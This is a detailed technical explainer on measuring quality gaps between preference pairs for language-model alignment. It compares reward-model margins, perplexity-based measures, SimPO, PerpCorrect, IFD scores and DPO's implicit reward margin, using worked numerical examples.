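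The order of the models is more informative, and it differed considerably from their order on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last in the competition, far below its position on RewardBench 2. In *RMGAP* it had the second-highest pairwise accuracy among the main models, at 67.99%. The Skywork model that led *RMGAP* came seventh in the competition, with 37.6% agreement. A developer who chose between these reward models using one test would get very different margins on disputed pairs than one who used the other.

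The usual remedy for errors that differ from model to model is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. The scores need a common scale first, or the model with the widest spread will dominate the average. Large disagreements within the ensemble can also identify pairs that need a human label. But averaging does not remove errors that the models share, such as rewarding a fluent but false explanation, and agreement between models with similar training data is weak evidence that they are right. An ensemble can also represent disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a set of reward functions so that the share favoring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it, though this does not by itself remove scoring errors.

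Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 disputed pairs labeled by the judge, which raised its overall RewardBench 2 score from 0.568 to 0.599. However, its score for staying on topic fell from 0.642 to 0.588, and its safety score fell from 0.780 to 0.764.

### Pairing the highest score with the lowest

Developers who generate their own preference data often sample several responses to each prompt, score them all and pair the best with the worst. Yang and colleagues describe this as the normal procedure when training alternates with the collection of new pairs. The score difference in such a pair is, on average, larger than the actual difference in quality, because scoring errors tend to raise the highest score and lower the lowest.

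Suppose that all the responses to a prompt are equally good, so every true gap is zero, and that the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the resulting average margin between the highest and lowest scores.

| Responses sampled | Average margin | Probability under the Bradley-Terry formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.76 |
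| 4 | 2.06 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.97 |

With eight samples, pure noise produces a margin that looks like 95% confidence. Sampling more responses makes the apparent gap larger without improving anything.

A reward model that is calibrated on random pairs can therefore be overconfident on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Suppose that all responses are equally good on half of the prompts, that true quality has a standard deviation of 2 on the other half, and that the scoring errors are the same as before. Among pairs with a margin of 4, prompts with no quality differences account for about 8% of random pairs, but about 60% of pairs made of the highest and lowest of eight responses. The scores of two equally good responses differ by more than 4 points only 0.5% of the time, while the highest and lowest scores among eight equally good responses differ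 by that much about 9% of the time.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a model judge calibrated on one distribution of comparisons may not be calibrated on comparisons selected from it. To rely on margins from best-against-worst pairs, a developer would have to check calibration on labelled pairs chosen in the same way.

Ensembles reduce the effect, but less so when their models make the same errors. With four reward models whose errors are independent, the average margin for eight equally good responses falls from 2.85 to 1.42. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 2.25, and adding more models cannot bring it below 2.01.

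Another remedy is to select the pair with one reward model and measure the pair's margin with a second model trained on different data. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's margin for equally good responses averages zero, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it averages 1.42. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which is about choosing the best option from a statistical model in general, constructs a case in which splitting the data does not help. The model is accurate on average but has the wrong form where data are sparse. The option with the best prediction lies in that region, and none of its predicted benefit is real.

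In 2022, Anthropic's researchers ran a related test with policies trained to maximize a reward model's score. Such training also selects for errors that raise the score. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first model to train the policy and the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later the second model's scores were lower. The researchers warn that the models may share weaknesses, in which case the difference between their scores understates how much the first model's scores were inflated.

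## Perplexity and other measures based on likelihood

Any language model can assign a probability to any text, whereas a reward model must first be trained on labelled pairs. Developers can therefore estimate the gap between two responses by checking which response a language model gives the higher probability. This needs no annotator and only one pass over each response.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

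A language model assigns each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, so the log-probabilities add up. For a response y of |y| tokens to a prompt x:

total log-probability: log π(y | x) = Σ log π(token t | x, earlier tokens)

average per token: a(y) = log π(y | x) / |y|

perplexity: PPL(y) = e^(−a(y))

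A perplexity of 4 means that the model assigned the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/4. The perplexity gap is the log-perplexity of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one, which equals a(chosen) − a(rejected). It is positive when the chosen response is more probable per token.

Totals and averages can rank the same pair in opposite ways, as in this example:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
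|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 50 |
| Average log-probability | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Total log-probability | −180 | −55 |
| Perplexity | 2.46 | 3.00 |

The rejected response has a total log-likelihood 125 higher than the chosen response, so the model is about 10⁵⁴ times as likely to produce the exact text of the rejected response. However, the chosen response has a lower perplexity, by 0.2.

### What dividing by length corrects and distorts

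No token has a probability above 1, so adding a token never raises a response's total log-probability and usually lowers it. Ignoring the marker that ends a response, a complete answer can never have a higher total than its first half. When two responses differ much in length, the difference between their totals therefore mostly reflects which one is shorter. Dividing each total by the number of tokens removes this penalty on length.

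It also lets predictable text make up for unpredictable text. Suppose the rejected response in the table ends with another 50 tokens of stock phrases, each with a log-probability of −0.1. Its total falls to −60, but its average rises to −0.6 and its perplexity drops to 1.82. That is below the chosen response's 2.46, so the padding reverses the ranking without improving the answer.

In pair A, predictable text can hide the one token that matters. Suppose each response has 20 tokens, and the model gives the correct first digit of the dose a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.01. If all the other tokens have the same probabilities in both responses, the total log-probabilities differ by log 90, or 4.5, and the perplexity gap is 4.5/20, or 0.225. If the same calculation came at the end of a 200-token explanation, the gap would be a tenth as large, 0.0225, even though the error would be just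 as dangerous and the probabilities of the two digits would be the same.

The table also includes a model that cannot multiply and pair B, the two correct explanations of the blue sky. In pair B, the chosen response is assumed to have 160 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.6, and the rejected response 40 tokens with an average of −1.0.

| | Difference in totals | Perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
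| Pair A, 20 tokens, model can multiply | 4.5 | 0.225 |
| Pair A, 200 tokens, model can multiply | 4.5 | 0.0225 |
| Pair A, model gives both digits the same probability | 0 | 0 |
| Pair B | −56 | 0.4 |

Both measures give a larger absolute gap for the trivial pair than for the dangerous one, and they rank the responses in pair B in opposite orders. The difference in totals works well for pair A only because its two responses have the same length and differ in only one token.

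The number of tokens also depends on how the model splits up text. For this reason, *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) leaves out length normalization when training on preferences in several languages. For example, if two responses have total log-likelihoods of −100 and −120 and each has 50 tokens, the gap in log-perplexity is 0.4. In a language that needs 150 tokens for the same text, the same totals give a gap of only 0.13. Perplexities from two models that split text differently are not comparable either.

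Pokharel and colleagues add a different quantity to their training loss, the chosen response's total log-probability divided by the rejected response's. In the last example, this ratio is 0.83 however the language's words are split into tokens. They say the ratio grows when the model favors the chosen response more strongly, but it shrinks because log-probabilities are negative. If the chosen response's total rises from −100 to −60 and the rejected response's stays the same, the ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.5. The ratio also doesn't correct for different lengths within a pair, and is 3.3 for the responses of 200 and 50 tokens.

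### Quality, familiarity and origin

There are reasons to expect some connection between likelihood and quality. Correct multiplications are more common in written text than any particular wrong one, so a capable model will usually find an arithmetic error improbable. Preference training should strengthen the connection. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive what a policy would look like if RLHF or DPO worked perfectly:

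log [π(chosen) / π(rejected)] = log [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] + (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

Here π_ref is the reference model, r is the hidden score from the Bradley-Terry model, and β is a constant that controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model. The last term is the quality gap as annotators see it. The term before it reflects whatever already made one text more probable than the other, such as length or wording.

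The reference term can easily be larger than the quality term. If 80% of annotators prefer a response, the score difference is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the quality term is 13.9. Suppose the totals for the 200-token and 50-token responses came from the reference model. That model then gives the rejected response a log-probability 125 higher, so even a perfectly trained policy would still put it about 111 higher. The implicit reward margin is based on subtracting the reference term to isolate the quality term.

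Per-token averages are less sensitive to length but still measure how familiar the text is to the model. A model's own samples tend to have low perplexity under that model, because sampling picks probable tokens most of the time. If one response in a pair comes from the scoring model or a closely related one, and the other comes from an unrelated model, the perplexity gap partly reflects which model produced each response. Datasets that mix responses from several models, such as UltraFeedback, have this problem. Sampling both responses from one model removes most of this difference, although one response may still use more common phrases.

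Copying from the prompt can also make a worse response more probable. Pokharel and colleagues give a real pair that resembles pair A, in which two German translations differ only in the last word. The better one translates "turncoat" as "Verräter", and the worse one leaves "Turncoat" in English. Before preference training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored the better translation 3.72 lower. The English word appears in the prompt, which may be why the model gave it a higher probability.

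Open-ended prompts cause a different problem, because the probability has to spread over many good answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measures the perplexity of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and uses GPT-5 to filter out questions that are too open-ended without their options. For example, nobody could guess which true statement answers "Which of the following is true?" without seeing the options, so the perplexity of that statement would be very large and mean little. A similar filter would remove much of an ordinary preference dataset, in which people ask for advice, stories or explanations. Among several good poems, perplexity would favor the one with the most predictable lines.

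Agreement between perplexity and the labels may not prove much if a language model supplied the labels. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) had language models judge solutions to mathematics problems, then sorted the solutions into ten groups by their perplexity under the judging model. The judges leaned more toward calling solutions wrong as perplexity rose. The paper interprets this as a bias toward text that resembles the judge's own. Perplexity and such a judge's labels could therefore agree because both favor familiar text.

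### Ranking accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured how often likelihood agrees with preference labels. Their metric, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They computed it with both total and length-normalized log-probabilities, using a random sample of 1,000 examples from each dataset. They tested models ranging from GPT-2 to 7 billion parameters, before and after preference training. The table gives the lowest and highest result for any model.

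| Dataset | Using totals | Using averages | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data (test set) | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% | 50% |
| SHP, replies on Reddit (test set) | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% | 50% |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% | 50% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback, exact order of four responses | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1–3.5% | 4.2% |

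The totals do worse than chance on most of these datasets, and the results hardly vary between models. On SHP, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both get 23.9%. Always picking the shorter response would produce the same pattern, since, as Chen and colleagues note, chosen responses are usually longer. Averages come closer to chance but rarely beat it by much. A developer who kept only the pairs with a positive perplexity gap would discard roughly half of Anthropic's dialogue data.

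The synthetic dataset is the exception, with most models above 90% accuracy when they use averages. Models wrote all the text in its pairs. If the chosen and rejected responses mostly came from different models, a difference in style could explain much of this accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that perplexity measures quality. The UltraFeedback figures look low because a model had to put all four responses in the correct order, so they are not comparable with the other rows.

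Chen and colleagues also calculated how high ranking accuracy would be after perfect training, using AlpacaFarm because it has several votes per pair. For Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO, they report an ideal accuracy of 90% to 100% depending on β, compared with an actual 42% when responses are ranked by total log-likelihood. I think the 90% is too high. It corresponds to β = 10, and they treat a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1. At that β, even a unanimous vote can reverse the reference model's ranking only if its total log-likelihoods for the two responses differ by less than about 0.7, and they commonly differ by far more. The actual accuracy is certainly low, but the shortfall may be smaller than these figures suggest.

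To see why training doesn't fix the rankings, they followed three models during DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the held-out loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mainly because the model widened the gap between responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

Because the DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model, it can fall far while the ranking stays wrong. Let c be the reference model's total log-probability for the rejected response minus its total for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.313 if c is 10 and to 0.049 if c is 30. For the pair in the worked example, where c is 125, it would have to fall below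 0.000004.

Low ranking accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model writes bad answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the Pythia model's answers with those of its reference model. The win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but as the policy moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy on the dataset's pairs kept rising.

### SimPO's length-normalized reward

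Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found a similar mismatch using averages. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. They suspected that this mattered, because the model generates text from its own probabilities without consulting the reference model. SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, therefore drops the reference model and uses this reward:

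r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x) = −β × log PPL(y)

The difference in reward between the two responses is β times the perplexity gap, so SimPO trains the perplexity gap directly. In the loss, Meng and colleagues also subtract a target margin γ from this difference, which pushes the model to put the chosen response clearly ahead. They recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. In the worked example, a β of 2 turns the perplexity gap of 0.2 into a reward difference of 0.4. With γ = 1, the loss is −log σ(0.4 − 1), or 1.04, so the pair still strongly affects training even though the ranking is already correct.

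In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, SimPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. (This is the share of comparisons in which a model judge prefers the model's answer, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage.) Without length normalization, SimPO's rate fell to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. When the chosen response is longer and its score isn't normalized, its total log-probability starts much lower than that of the rejected response, and training can make up the difference only by inflating the probabilities of tokens in long responses.

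Length normalization alone explains little of SimPO's lead on this model. With the normalization but no target margin, SimPO's win rate was 16.8%, only slightly above DPO's. But on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, SimPO without the target margin reached 30.9%, close to the full method's 32.1% and well ahead of DPO's 26.8%.

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length doesn't make it independent of length. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.34 after SimPO training, 0.59 after DPO, and 0.82 after SimPO without length normalization. Longer responses therefore tended to have lower perplexity under all three models, perhaps because later tokens have more context to help predict them.

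Increasing the target margin made SimPO models rank more held-out pairs correctly, but their win rate rose and then fell. This agrees with the results on the Pythia model, although the training losses differ. A wider perplexity gap is evidence that the model has fitted the labels, but not independent evidence that the labels are right, especially for pairs the model was trained on.

The two papers disagree about whether to compare averages. Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-likelihood approximately guides generation. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so a ranking based on them may mean little in practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) takes the first view, describing SimPO's reward as matching the likelihood ranking at generation time, and adds that DPO often violates that ranking. The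 match holds only for averages, so a model that samples one token at a time would still produce the rejected response in the worked example far more often than the chosen one, whatever SimPO's reward for each.

### Finding wrong labels

Perplexity may be more useful for finding mislabelled pairs than for measuring the size of a gap. If a model has learned what good answers look like, a pair whose chosen response is much less probable than its rejected one may have swapped labels. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its PerpCorrect method on this idea.

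PerpCorrect first trains a surrogate model, used only for checking labels, on a small set of pairs whose labels are known to be correct. The surrogate then computes the perplexity gap for every pair in the noisy training set. The method treats a pair's label as reliable if the gap is very large and positive, and as reliably wrong if it is very large and negative. It swaps the labels of the second group and trains the surrogate further on both groups, which should make it better at distinguishing right labels from wrong ones. Finally, the surrogate scores the whole dataset again, and the method swaps the labels of pairs whose gap is negative enough. Developers can train the actual policy on the corrected data with DPO or reinforcement learning.

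Suppose the surrogate gives a chosen response a perplexity of 3.0 and the rejected one 2.0. The perplexity gap is log 2 − log 3, or −0.41. Whether PerpCorrect swaps the labels depends on how the gaps are distributed, because a surrogate that assigns somewhat lower perplexity to short or plain answers could produce a gap of −0.41 even when the label is correct.

Kong and colleagues tested PerpCorrect with Llama 2 7B on dialogue data in which 10% to 40% of the labels were wrong. They compared it with ordinary DPO, two versions of DPO whose losses allow for label noise, and the corresponding reinforcement-learning methods. They report that PerpCorrect gave the best results.

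The surrogate has learned from trusted preference labels, so its perplexities partly reflect those labels, much as a reward model's scores do. This result is therefore not evidence that an ordinary language model's perplexity measures quality. The trusted pairs also have to resemble the noisy ones. If one writer produced most of the chosen responses in a dataset and another produced most of the rejected ones, the surrogate could find swapped labels by recognizing the writer, and it would then do worse on data where both responses have the same author.

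Randomly swapped labels are also easier to detect than many real mistakes. A random swap affects obvious pairs as often as subtle ones, whereas an annotator is most likely to mislabel a pair like pair A. The surrogate could correct that label only if it could multiply and the other tokens did not outweigh the deciding digit.

Later methods change other parts of the procedure. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) corrects the training objective and does not need perfect examples. It reports error rates of up to 40% in real preference datasets. If so, the highest noise level in the PerpCorrect tests is realistic, though the type of noise may not be. *PLC-DPO* (2026) replaces perplexity with the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model and sorts pairs into correct, swapped and tied. Pair B fits the tied category, because swapping its labels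 would be no more accurate than keeping them.

### How much the prompt helps

A response can have low perplexity simply because it consists of common phrases, whatever the question was. One way to correct for this is to compute the response's perplexity again without the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced such a measure, the instruction-following-difficulty score, to select single responses for instruction tuning. It divides the average loss per token with the prompt by the average loss without it:

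IFD = [−(1/|y|) × log π(y | x)] / [−(1/|y|) × log π(y)]

A score of 0.6 means that the prompt reduces the loss by 40%. A score above 1 means that the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the prompt and response don't match. They discard those examples and keep the ones with the highest scores below 1, because they think a model has the most to learn from examples where the prompt still helps it little. Before scoring, they train the model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples so that it can follow basic instructions.

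Their selection worked well for chat. In a comparison by three people, a model trained on about 5% of the Alpaca dataset won on 49 of 100 prompts and lost on 26 against a model trained on all of it. But it scored lower on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with 36.5 against 41.7. These results concern single responses and don't establish that the score used for selection measures a difference between two responses.

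*Quality over Quantity* (2026) still uses the cutoff at 1, applying it to training data for Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. There is less agreement on how to interpret high scores below the cutoff. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats them as a sign of ambiguous or unhelpful instructions, while Li and colleagues select high-scoring examples as the most useful. The score alone is not enough to tell a demanding instruction from a vague one.

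Some later papers also use a different formula under the same name. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) divides perplexities instead of losses. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but they can order examples differently:

| | Loss with prompt | Loss without prompt | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Response 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

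The prompt helps more with response 2 under the original formula, but more with response 1 under the perplexity formula. The logarithm of the perplexity version equals −(1/|y|) × log [π(y | x) / π(y)], where log [π(y | x) / π(y)] is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable the prompt makes the response.

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) apply the perplexity version of the score to preference pairs by subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. This is one of the few recent tests of a perplexity-based measure for pairs, and they call the measure unreliable because its results varied greatly across datasets.

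The score can miss an error that a model can detect without the prompt. Both responses in Pair A contain "15 × 12 =", so a model can predict the next digit equally well with or without the prompt. Suppose again that the correct digit has a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.01, and that the other 19 tokens have an average loss of 0.5 with the prompt and 1.5 without it. The ratio of perplexities is 0.39 for both responses, so the gap is exactly zero even though the model can multiply. The ratio of losses, however, is 0.34 for the correct dose and 0.43 for the wrong one. If the responses said only "Give 180 mg" and "Give 480 mg", the model would need the prompt to work out the digit, and both versions of the score would show a gap.

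## The implicit reward margin

The implicit reward margin is meant to remove the influence of length and wording from a response's log-probability by subtracting the log-probability that the reference model gives to the same text. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, the margin of a pair is:

margin = β × [log (π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log (π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Each of the two terms, multiplied by β, is the implicit reward of one response. The formula follows from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

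### From the training objective to the DPO loss

In symbols, the objective for each prompt is:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log (π / π_ref) over the same responses. It is zero only when π and π_ref give every response the same probability. A larger β increases the penalty for divergence.

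Rafailov and colleagues get from this objective to a loss on preference pairs in four steps.

1. *Find the best policy.* Define π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can then be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy has no effect on the first term, and the second is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.
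2. *Solve for the reward.* Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log (π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
3. *Subtract.* Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between the rewards of two responses.
4. *Insert the difference into the Bradley-Terry model.* The probability of preferring the chosen response is then σ(margin), and replacing the unknown π\* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for one pair, −log σ(margin).

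A prompt with only three possible responses shows how the cancelling works. With β = 1, Z is 5.35 and its logarithm is 1.68.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.68 |
| Fair | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.68 |
| Good | 2 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Every implicit reward is 1.68 below the true reward, so the differences between rewards are exactly right. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form of reward can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

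In practice the policy in training is not the best policy, and its margin need not match the true difference. Take the 200-token chosen response and the 50-token rejected one, with total log-probabilities of −180 and −55 under the reference model, and suppose that some training has changed them as follows:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −180 | −55 | −125 |
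| Policy | −172 | −57 | −115 |
| Change | +8 | −2 | +10 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The margin of 1.0 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.313. The policy still gives the rejected response a log-probability 115 higher than the chosen one.

### Before, during and after training

At the start of ordinary DPO training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The implicit reward margin is therefore zero for every pair, however much worse the rejected response is, and a developer cannot use it to sort data before training.

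Once training begins, the margin measures how far the policy has moved toward the label. If the policy has already trained on a pair, the margin can be large even when the label is wrong. On a held-out pair, the margin reflects what the policy has generalized from other pairs. Partway through the first pass over a dataset, the policy has trained on only some of the pairs, so a ranking by margin partly reflects the order in which the pairs came up.

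Developers can judge the pair itself by using a selector model that has already finished preference training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses a DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the selector, along with its checkpoint from before DPO, and trains other models on the selected pairs. Each pair requires four evaluations because both models process both responses. If the selector was trained on the same public dataset, its margins may partly reflect memorized labels.

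The margin measures everything that changed between the two checkpoints, so its meaning also depends on the choice of the earlier one. In one test, Qi and colleagues used a base Gemma 2 model as the reference for its instruction-tuned version, so the margin included the effects of learning to follow instructions at all. Reward models trained on the selected pairs still scored 74.9% on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the Llama selector, 75.0% for a third selector and 71.9% for a random selection. They think the selectors' scores are similar because different selectors rank the difficulty of pairs consistently. Similar scores don't establish this, because different subsets could be equally useful.

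A selector's margin can also be small because the reference model already favored the chosen response. In pair A, suppose the reference model gives the correct first digit of the dose a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.01, and preference training changes these to 0.95 and 0.005. With everything else equal, the log-ratios differ by 0.75, so the margin at β = 0.1 is only 0.075. The trained model separates the two doses very well, but it learned most of that before preference training, and the margin measures only the change since then.

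### Different quantities under one name

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so a pair that the selector ranks the wrong way around comes before a pair with a margin of zero. Huang and colleagues instead use the absolute value of the current policy's margin. In their mislabelled example, the language model scored the correct answer 5.5 points higher, so the signed margin is −5.5. A developer who wants small margins would rank this pair near the top by signed margin and near the bottom by absolute margin.

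Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument for small margins covers only margins of zero or more, where the training signal is strongest at zero. They describe negative margins as undesirable because these indicate an inverted preference. But their procedure picks the lowest margins first, so if more than 10% of a dataset has negative margins, a 10% selection consists entirely of pairs on which the selector disagrees with the label.

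*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "absolute" in yet another sense. Its absolute margin is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, with no reference model, and it can be negative. SimPO's reward also leaves out the reference model, but it divides the log-probability by response length. The difference between two responses' SimPO rewards is usually nonzero before training.

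The table computes each version for the pair in the worked example.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Signed margin | 0.8 − (−0.2) | 1.0 |
| Absolute value of the margin | size of 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin with each implicit reward divided by length | 0.8/200 − (−0.2/50) | 0.008 |
| SimPO reward difference, β = 2 | 2 × (−0.86 + 1.14) | 0.56 |
| Yuan and colleagues' absolute margin | −172 − (−57) | −115 |

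### The effect of β

For a fixed policy and reference model, the margin is proportional to β. The change of 10 in the worked example gives a margin of 0.1 at β = 0.01, 1 at β = 0.1 and 5 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarization, and Yuan and colleagues use 0.01 in one of their main comparisons.

In a perfectly trained policy, however, the margin equals the true reward difference at any β. A smaller β requires a larger change in the probabilities. A reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between the two responses by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Reading a selector's margin as a preference probability therefore requires the β used to train the selector.

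β doesn't affect the order of pairs under one selector, because it multiplies every margin by the same positive number. It does affect the order when a developer subtracts implicit margins from reward-model margins, as Huang and colleagues do. The reward model alone determines that order when β is close to zero, and the implicit margin determines it when β is very large.

Developers who copy formulas between papers may also apply β twice. Qi and colleagues include β in their definition of the implicit reward, then multiply the margin by β again in their loss. With β = 0.1, that formula gives a margin of 1.0 a loss of 0.644 instead of 0.313. The extra β does not affect their ranking.

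### The effect of length

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes the penalty that a long response starts with, but not every effect of length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes in each token's log-probability add up in a long response. In the worked example, training raised the average log-probability of the chosen tokens by 0.04 and lowered that of the rejected tokens by the same amount. The chosen response accounts for four fifths of the margin because it has four times as many tokens.

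This can make the trivial pair look more important than the dangerous one. Suppose pair B's chosen explanation has 160 tokens and its rejected one has 40, and a selector has learned to write longer, bulleted answers. If it raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 and lowers that of each rejected token by 0.05, the margin at β = 0.1 is 1.0, more than ten times pair A's 0.075. For pair A to reach 1.0, the selector would have to reduce the wrong digit's probability from 0.01 to about 0.0000005, even if it gave the correct digit a probability of 1.

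Implicit rewards can be corrected for length by dividing each one by the number of tokens in the response, though this can change which response scores higher, as it can with plain log-probabilities. In 2025, Qi and colleagues tested this correction on Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs. They selected the 10% of pairs with the smallest raw margins and, separately, the 10% with the smallest length-normalized margins, then trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on each selection. For comparison, they also trained on the longest 10% of pairs, a random 10% and the full dataset.

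| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, smallest raw margins | 75.9% |
| 10%, smallest length-normalized margins | 74.2% |
| 10%, longest pairs | 73.0% |
| 10%, random | 71.9% |
| Full dataset | 78.1% |

Normalization lowered accuracy in all four benchmark categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that long responses provide more signal to learn from, and that normalization favors short responses with a few improbable tokens. Length may explain part of the raw margin's success, since choosing the longest pairs produced over a quarter of the raw margin's improvement over random selection. The pairs with the smallest raw margins were also about 7% longer than average.

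The test gives one score per method and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so the 1.7-point difference may be partly due to chance. The test also measures how useful the selected pairs are for training, and a normalized margin could estimate the quality gap better but still select less useful pairs.

### When both responses become less likely

Because the margin is a difference, it can grow while the policy becomes less likely to produce the chosen response. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. In the worked example, suppose training lowers the chosen response's log-probability from −180 to −190 and the rejected response's from −55 to −85. The margin at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (−10 + 30), or 2.0, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. Both figures improve even though the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response.

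The lost probability must go to other responses, and the loss for this pair does not ensure that they are good. Suppose that when asked for the child's dose in pair A, a model answers 180 mg, the correct dose, 30% of the time, 480 mg 30% of the time and some other wrong dose 40% of the time. After training, the three shares are 15%, 1% and 84%. The margin has risen from 0 to 0.27, but the parent now gets a wrong dose 85% of the time instead of 70%.

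The probability of the chosen response should sometimes fall. In the example with three possible responses, an annotator would choose Fair over Poor, but the best policy lowers the probability of both because Good is better than either. A response should become more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.68 in that example. This term cancels in the derivation of DPO, so the loss for the pair provides no information about whether the chosen response should become more or less likely.

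The DPO weight limits how far such changes go, since it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model without this weight, to raise the log-probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this training can always improve its objective by lowering the rejected response's log-probability further. On summarization, the resulting model produced meaningless text that repeated a single word.

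Another remedy is to add a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues tried five strengths of this term on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The best one raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response was more probable rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. They do not report how the chosen responses' probabilities changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much displacement occurred or how much the extra term prevented.

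### When training eases off early

Yuan and colleagues use the term "premature satisfaction" for cases in which DPO reduces a pair's training weight although the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. In their example, β is 1 and the reference model puts the rejected response ahead by 3 in log-probability. Training reduces this lead to 1, so the implicit reward margin is 2. The pair's weight has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.119, although the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

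Reference models often assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B as reference models for UltraFeedback. Better-trained versions favored the rejected response less often, but even a version trained with SimPO did so in about 45% of pairs. The comparison used total log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer responses, so some of these cases may occur only because the chosen response is longer.

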